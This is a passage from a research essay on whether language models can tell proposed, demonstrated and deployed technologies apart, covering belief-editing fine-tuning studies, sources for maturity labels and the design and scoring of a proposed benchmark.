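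The comparison isn't perfect, because the models' training data covered different years. Most questions were also about sports and awards, and even the model trained in order chose correctly between two answers about 2024 only 58% of the time. Still, favouring recent facts should help with products whose status has changed, although a model might retain the fact that a service has stopped and lose the fact that it ever ran.

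A developer could also supply current statuses in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model to believe whatever facts its prompt listed, using 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. This worked better than giving the list to the original model, but the resulting beliefs were less robust to argument than those from ordinary synthetic-document fine-tuning. That may be acceptable for a driverless taxi service that starts and stops within months, since someone can correct the list without retraining the model.

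### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These fine-tuning experiments train a model on thousands of consistent documents about one claim, all grouped together. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in the claim usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In pretraining, documents about one device are scattered among billions of others. Some describe a plan, some a trial and some a finished product, and the data may include many unlabelled copies of a press release alongside a labelled one.

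Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied contradictory documents by training small models from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score compares the correct solution's probability with that of all the wrong solutions the researcher's program could have produced:

Share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P(wrong))

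A model that only reproduced how often it had seen each solution would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When they followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, which Krestnikov interprets as no preference for the truth. A different false rule gave 55.6%, so consistency alone doesn't determine the score.

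Exaggeration in technology news may often resemble the consistent errors, since many stories repeat the same press release. The comparison is loose, because a model can't calculate whether a product has gone on sale the way it can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem.

Pretraining could also make labels work better. A model could learn what a label means by seeing it beside millions of different technologies, particularly if the deployed ones had manuals and reviews and the proposed ones did not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn from such patterns, which fine-tuning on a single claim does not provide. Settling either possibility would require pretraining a model on text labelled by maturity.

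### How far fiction can stand in for a proposal

Some texts present a plan as an accomplished fact, such as a patent's present-tense example or a brochure for an unbuilt device. For these texts, labels of fiction or falsehood are the best substitutes for a "proposed" label, which would conflict with the text much as the warnings conflicted with the invented documents. Warnings also had the least effect on plausible claims, and most proposed technologies are plausible, so models would probably fail to keep the label here too.

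The documents in these experiments asserted their claims outright. A carefully worded announcement, such as "The company plans to open a factory in 2028", is instead a true statement about a plan, and its verb shows the status. The 9% figure therefore probably overstates how often a model would fail to retain the status of an honestly described plan.

Penman's remedy would need more changes. In one example, the teacher calls an invented polymer fictional, along with the researcher and institute behind it. With a real proposal, the researcher and institute exist and only the product doesn't, so "fictional" would be the wrong frame. The Redwood version is a better starting point because it records where a claim came from. A similar frame could be "announced in March 2026 and not built at that date". Without the date, the model would keep calling the product a proposal after the company had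 built it.

Separating *demonstrated* from *deployed* would be even harder. A report of a successful trial is true, so a label would have to limit what the model concludes from the trial rather than mark the report as false. Goggles also applies a single frame to a whole document, so it would mislabel part of any press release that mixes results with plans.

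## How to build a test of the three-way distinction

No existing benchmark would show a developer whether training a model on text labelled by maturity had worked. Pęzik and colleagues measure when a model's knowledge ends, but not whether it knows what stage a technology has reached. Other benchmarks, several of them reviewed in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), test knowledge of facts that change. One of them, evolveQA, takes its questions from dated reports by two cloud computing services and the World Health Organization. Models' accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. RAIL does rate maturity, but its creators had no expert ratings to check it against.

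*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) used a language model to check robot-control systems against a list of criteria for industrial maturity, and had an expert independently rate three of the systems. The language model rarely marked a criterion as met when the expert had not, but it missed 22.6% of the criteria that the expert considered met. The comparison covers very few systems, and the criteria concern fitness for industry, so it doesn't show whether a language model can tell that a robot is in use.

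The following design for a direct test is a proposal that nobody has tried.

### What an item asks

Each item names a technology, a use, a place and a date, and the model gives a probability for each stage. One item could be "orforglipron, for weight loss, in the United States, on 1 March 2026". The US Food and Drug Administration approved this drug on 1 April, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). On 1 March the drug had completed its trials but pharmacies couldn't sell it yet, so the right answer is *demonstrated*.

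If each item gives a date, its answer stays correct. Benchmarks without dates become outdated and, as *Time Present and Time Past* notes, then penalise the models with the newest information. The labels should also rest only on evidence that was public by the item's date. If a drug trial ended in March and its positive results came out in August, the label for an item dated May should not rely on those results.

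A test that uses only probabilities could overstate how well a model does in conversation. In evolveQA, models often gave an outdated answer in their own words even though they picked the current one from a list. For a sample of items, testers should also ask an ordinary question, such as "Can I get orforglipron for weight loss?", and have people judge which stage the reply implies.

### Where the labels could come from

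Drug approvals have exact dates and uses, but they only show that a company may sell a drug. Lexchin (2020), in *How long do new medicines take to reach Canadian patients*, found that companies eventually marketed between 83% and 96% of the drugs that Canada approved from 2014 to 2018, depending on the year, and took 133 days on average to do so. Canada's drug database records when each product first went on sale. That date is a better label for *deployed* than the approval date, although a drug on sale may still have few users.

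The place matters because companies often test a drug in countries where they don't sell it. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* followed 34 drugs for five years after FDA approval. By then, only five had approval in every country where companies had tested them.

Trial registries could help separate *proposed* from *demonstrated* treatments. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, where registration is mandatory for trials in the United States and for treatments seeking FDA approval, according to Our World in Data's *Number of clinical trials by status* (2025). Registration shows only that somebody planned to test a treatment, and the results are often missing. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under its reporting rules had no results in the registry. It added that companies often fail to disclose negative results.

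The status fields are unreliable too, because investigators have to update their own records. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* checked the records of 490 registered COVID-19 trials two years later and found that investigators had not properly updated 66.7% of them. More than a third of the trials past their completion date were still labeled "recruiting". A test that copied its labels from such a registry would mark a well-informed model wrong. The registry is better for finding candidate trials, whose results annotators can then look up.

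The FDA also lists authorised medical devices that use AI. It finds them mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list isn't comprehensive. A device that isn't on the list may therefore still be authorised.

Its presence doesn't prove much about patients either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Most devices reach the market by being "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which doesn't usually require a new trial. But for some uses, the evidence is stronger than the title suggests. An accuracy test can demonstrate that software marks possible tumours on a scan, even if nobody has checked whether patients live longer. "Marks possible tumours" and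 "reduces cancer deaths" should therefore be separate items with separate labels.

Insurance claims can show whether doctors use an authorised device. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found 14,133 uses of AI software among about 16 million American adults between 2018 and 2023. Three-quarters of these were for one service, which estimates blood flow to the heart from a scan. Claims are good evidence that a device is in use, but their absence is poor evidence that it isn't, because they may miss software that comes inside a scanner or that a hospital installs on its own systems.

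The International Energy Agency's (IEA) guide to clean energy technologies is probably the best single source for the border between *demonstrated* and *deployed*. The agency rates each entry on a readiness scale and separately checks whether use is growing. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), around 115 technologies are commercially available (level 9 on the scale) but still undeployed, and almost 80 of them reached that level more than five years ago. They would make excellent test items, because a model that equates "commercially available" with "in use" would get all of them wrong.

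The ratings in the IEA's *ETP Clean Energy Technology Guide* are worldwide, so they don't show what stage a technology has reached in a particular country. The guide's page warns that entries often change between downloads and gives no guarantee of accuracy. Testers would need to save a dated copy and check a sample of its ratings against other evidence.

The World Economic Forum's *Tech Maturity Index* (2026) covers more fields, but its categories match the three stages poorly. It sorts the components of emerging technologies into "genesis", "custom built", "product" and "commodity". "Genesis" covers early experiments, whether or not they worked, and "custom built" covers early adoption, which could mean a pilot or a product with regular customers. Test builders could use the index to find technologies to include, but annotators would have to label them from scratch.

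The table compares the five sources. The registry figures come from Chen's *Medical Device Clinical Trials on ClinicalTrials.gov by the Numbers (2026)*, and the device total comes from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs gives the date the device list was last updated.

| Source | Size | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA list of new drugs | 46 approvals in 2026 | Latest approval 9 October 2026 | FDA |
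| ClinicalTrials.gov | 593,334 studies, 79,112 with results | 10 July 2026 | Sponsors and investigators report on their own trials |
| FDA list of AI devices | 1,614 devices | Updated 4 September 2026, with decisions up to 29 June | FDA |
| IEA guide | 640 technologies | 2026, updated yearly | IEA analysts and experts from its research programmes |
| World Economic Forum index | No total given | January 2026 | Not stated |

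These sources mostly cover medicine and energy. Robots, consumer products and most software have no comparable register, so annotators would have to work from price lists, service areas, test reports and customers' accounts. A first version could have 600 items, with 50 for each stage in each of four fields: drugs, medical devices, energy, and software and robots. Each stage would then have 200 items, so an accuracy of 75% on one stage would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Items about the same technology at different dates would add less information than the same number of items about separate technologies.

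### Separating reading from memory

Real technologies can't show whether a model has read a text properly, because it may already know the answer. Part of the test should therefore use short texts about invented technologies, in sets that differ only in status. For example, each text in one set could describe a paint that changes colour where steel begins to crack, and include one of these sentences:

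| Stage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Proposed | Engineers plan to try the paint on a closed bridge. |
| Demonstrated | Engineers tried the paint on a closed bridge, and it marked every crack. |
| Deployed | Engineers use the paint on their bridges every year. |

The model should get credit for a set only if it classifies all three texts correctly. Random guessing would succeed on one set in 27, and a model that gave every text the same stage would never succeed. Another version of a text could keep the stage the same and add praise, such as "this astonishing paint". If the praise moved the answer towards *deployed*, the model would be responding to tone.

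For real technologies, testers should ask the model each question twice, once from memory and once with dated documents that contain enough evidence to answer it. They can then compare the two answers to identify the likely cause of an error.

| From memory | With documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the status and can read the evidence |
| Wrong | Right | Its knowledge is missing or out of date |
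| Right | Wrong | It misread the documents |
| Wrong | Wrong | It can't judge this kind of evidence |

A single item can fall in any row by chance, so the proportions matter more than individual cases. The test needs to use saved copies of the documents so that later edits don't change the answer.

### Before and after the cutoff

Items should cover dates well before the model's training cutoff and dates after its release. Because stated cutoffs are unreliable, it would be safer to leave out the months in between or report them separately. Questions about post-release dates can test whether the model becomes less certain as time passes, but they can't fairly require it to give the right stage from memory.

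The IEA's figures give a rough idea of how much less certain it should be. Of almost 400 designs that weren't yet on the market, around 40% have moved up at least one step since 2020. Over five years, that is equivalent to about 10% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.40)^(1/5) ≈ 0.10

A model asked about such a technology a year after its cutoff should therefore allow for roughly a one-in-ten chance of progress. The chance that the stage has changed is smaller, because a technology that moves from a small prototype to a large one is still *demonstrated*. Testers could calculate a similar rate for each field and compare the models with a simple program that applies that rate to each technology's last known stage. A model that does no better than the program adds little to an old list of technologies and their stages.

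Half of the items should concern technologies whose stage changed during the period, and the other half technologies whose stage stayed the same. Otherwise a model could score well by assuming that every technology has changed stage, or that none has. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes a way to find questions whose answers change over time. A language model labels each question three times, and the majority label is used. This method was 90% accurate and missed none of the time-sensitive questions.

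The questions could also leak into later training data. Pęzik and colleagues keep theirs private and run evaluations for developers who ask. A maturity test could do the same with its questions about real technologies, and could publish its invented texts as examples if testers write new ones for each round.

### Technologies that people gave up on

A substantial share of the items should cover abandoned technologies because, if the argument from text volume is right, models do worst on them. These technologies are also the hardest to find. *Repurposing of NKA inhibitors (‘cardiac glycosides’)*, a review of trials of one family of heart drugs for new purposes, counted 19 trials that investigators had terminated or withdrawn, only three of which had led to a publication.

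An abandoned technology should get the stage that its evidence and current use support. A battery that worked in a laboratory before its maker went bankrupt is still *demonstrated*, and so is a product that worked but has left the market. The test could include a separate yes-or-no question about whether anyone is still developing or selling the technology. Without that question, a model could get the stage right and still leave a user waiting for a product that no one is working on.

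### Agreement between annotators

At least two people should label each item independently from the same evidence, with a third to settle disagreements. Vasquez and colleagues note that expert readiness ratings are slow, costly and inconsistent, so the test should publish how often its annotators agreed, corrected for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

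Suppose two annotators agree on 85% of items. If they use each stage equally often, they would agree on 33% by chance, and κ is 0.78. If they both label 80% of items as *deployed* and 10% as each of the other two stages, chance agreement is 66% and κ falls to 0.56.

Annotators will still disagree about some items, particularly pilots. Testers could keep these items and average the model's scores against each annotator's label, since dropping them would make the test easier than real questions are. If two annotators chose *demonstrated* and one chose *deployed*, the best possible answer under a proper scoring rule would be 67% *demonstrated* and 33% *deployed*.

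Language models could help sort candidates, but they shouldn't decide the final labels. The missed criteria in the robot study show that models can be too strict, and a model that supplied the labels would have an unfair advantage when tested on them.

### The ranked probability score

Suppose a technology is still proposed. Model A assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to proposed, demonstrated and deployed, while Model B assigns 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Both assign 0.2 to the correct label, but Model B's answer is worse because it puts most of its probability two stages too late.

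The Brier score for three categories adds up the squared gaps for each category, so it can't tell the two apart:

Model A: (0.2 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 1.14

Model B: (0.2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.7 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 1.14

The *ranked probability score*, which dates from 1969, takes the order into account. It adds up the probabilities as far as each border between stages and compares the totals with the truth. For three stages there are two borders:

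Ranked score = (P₁ − T₁)² + (P₂ − T₂)²

Here P₁ is the probability of *proposed*, and P₂ is the probability of *proposed* or *demonstrated* together. T₁ and T₂ are 1 if the true stage falls in that group and 0 if it doesn't. For a proposed technology, both are 1:

Model A: (0.2 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65

Model B: (0.2 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13

Lower is better, so Model A does clearly better. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) uses a very similar example from medicine, where an error of two classes could mean diagnosing a healthy patient as severely ill.

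The score can be understood as the sum of two ordinary Brier scores, one for whether the technology has got past *proposed* and one for whether it has reached *deployed*. Each rewards honest probabilities, so their sum does too. With only two categories there is only one such question, and the score is the ordinary Brier score, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes.

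Some researchers divide the total by the number of categories minus one, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does. That would give 0.325 and 0.565 here. The models rank the same either way, but results from the two versions can't be compared directly, so people who build a test have to state which version they use.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked score. All proper scores rate a perfect forecast best on average, but they often rank imperfect forecasts differently. The ranked score can even rate a model higher for giving the truth a lower probability. If the truth is *proposed*, an answer of 0.3 for proposed, 0 for demonstrated and 0.7 for deployed scores 0.98, while 0.2, 0.8 and 0 gets a better (lower) score of 0.64. The alternative is a logarithmic score, which uses only the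 probability given to the true stage and would rate the first answer higher.

The ranked score penalizes probability placed two stages from the truth more than probability placed one stage away, which seems right for maturity. Someone told that a proposed treatment has passed a trial is misled, but someone told that hospitals already use it may also try to book an appointment. The logarithmic score has the further problem that it gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns 0% to the truth even once. Still, publishing both scores would show whether the ranking of models depends on which one is used.

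### Why the cautious model must not win

A test should measure more than how often models overstate maturity, even though hype is the usual worry. The table shows why, using invented numbers for 30 technologies at each stage. The cautious model narrows every technology down to two neighbouring stages and always picks the earlier one. The other model tries to pick the right one.

| True stage | Cautious: proposed | Cautious: demonstrated | Cautious: deployed | Other: proposed | Other: demonstrated | Other: deployed |
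|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 30 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| Demonstrated | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Deployed | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 24 |

The cautious model never overstates a technology's maturity, while the other model does so ten times. But the cautious model gets only 30 of the 90 items right, while the other gets 70. The cautious model would tell people that an available treatment is still in trials. An instruction can cause this excess caution, as the strict prompt in SoundnessBench did.

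Counting correct answers can still favor the cautious model if most of the technologies are only *proposed*. If 80 of the 90 were *proposed* and five were at each of the other stages, the cautious model would be right 89% of the time, and the other model, with the same error rates as before, about 80%. Testers should therefore include equal numbers of technologies at each stage, or calculate accuracy for each stage and average the three figures.

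The cautious model also does badly on the ranked score. If both models gave 100% to each of their answers in the table, the cautious one would average 0.67 and the other 0.24. Giving one-third to every stage, which requires no knowledge, would average 0.44.

### When one error costs more than another

No single weighting of errors suits everyone who asks about technology. Overstating a drug's maturity could lead a patient to give up an effective treatment for one that doesn't exist yet. For a security team, understatement may be worse, such as being told that an attack is only theoretical when criminals already use it.

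It is tempting to build the costs into the score by multiplying the penalty for overstatement, say by four. That would break the score. Take the question of whether a technology is *deployed*, and let q be the model's real estimate and p the probability it states. The expected penalty becomes:

q(1 − p)² + 4(1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q / (q + 4(1 − q)). A model that estimated the chance at 50% would score best by answering 20%, so the test would train it to misreport its estimates.

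Costs belong in the decision that follows. If wrongly calling a technology deployed costs C and wrongly denying it costs D, a person should act as if it is deployed only when:

p > C / (C + D)

If a wrong "yes" carries a penalty of 4 and a wrong "no" a penalty of 1, the threshold for answering "yes" is 80%, and if the penalties are reversed, it is 20%. People with either set of penalties can use the same honestly reported probability, and testers could report how each model would do at several thresholds. Testers can also give one border more weight than the other, for example by doubling the term for *deployed*, because the doubled term still rewards a model for reporting its probability honestly.

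### When the stages are not in order

The ranked score assumes that a technology goes from *proposed* to *demonstrated* to *deployed*. Software is often deployed without being demonstrated first. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a program that more than half of US hospitals had installed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with the condition.

For technologies that don't go from proposed to demonstrated to deployed in that order, the test should include separate yes-or-no questions about whether people regularly use the technology and whether anyone has shown that it works for the stated use. Each question should have its own Brier score. The three-stage question can stay for the others.

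*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) offers a way to score stages that branch. Its Resistance score treats categories as points joined by links, and penalises probability more the further it is from the true category. If the categories form a straight line, it equals the ranked score. If every category is linked to every other, so that there is no order, it becomes a rescaled Brier score.

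Testers might add a fourth category, *abandoned after a successful test*, linked only to *demonstrated*. The score is simple to calculate when the links form no loops, because cutting any link then splits the categories into two groups. For each link, testers add up the probability assigned to one group, subtract 1 if the true category is in that group, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares over all the links.

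Take a technology that its developers have abandoned, and two models that both give *abandoned* 0.3 and *proposed* 0. One puts 0.6 on *demonstrated* and 0.1 on *deployed*, and the other puts 0.1 on *demonstrated* and 0.6 on *deployed*. Going through the links to *proposed*, *deployed* and *abandoned* in turn:

Mostly demonstrated: 0² + 0.1² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.50

Mostly deployed: 0² + 0.6² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.85

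The model that classifies the abandoned technology as in use scores lower, as it should. But the testers choose the links, and a different choice could change the ranking. If they linked *abandoned* to *deployed* because the product had once been on sale, that model would score higher than the other. Testers should therefore publish the links before they run any models.
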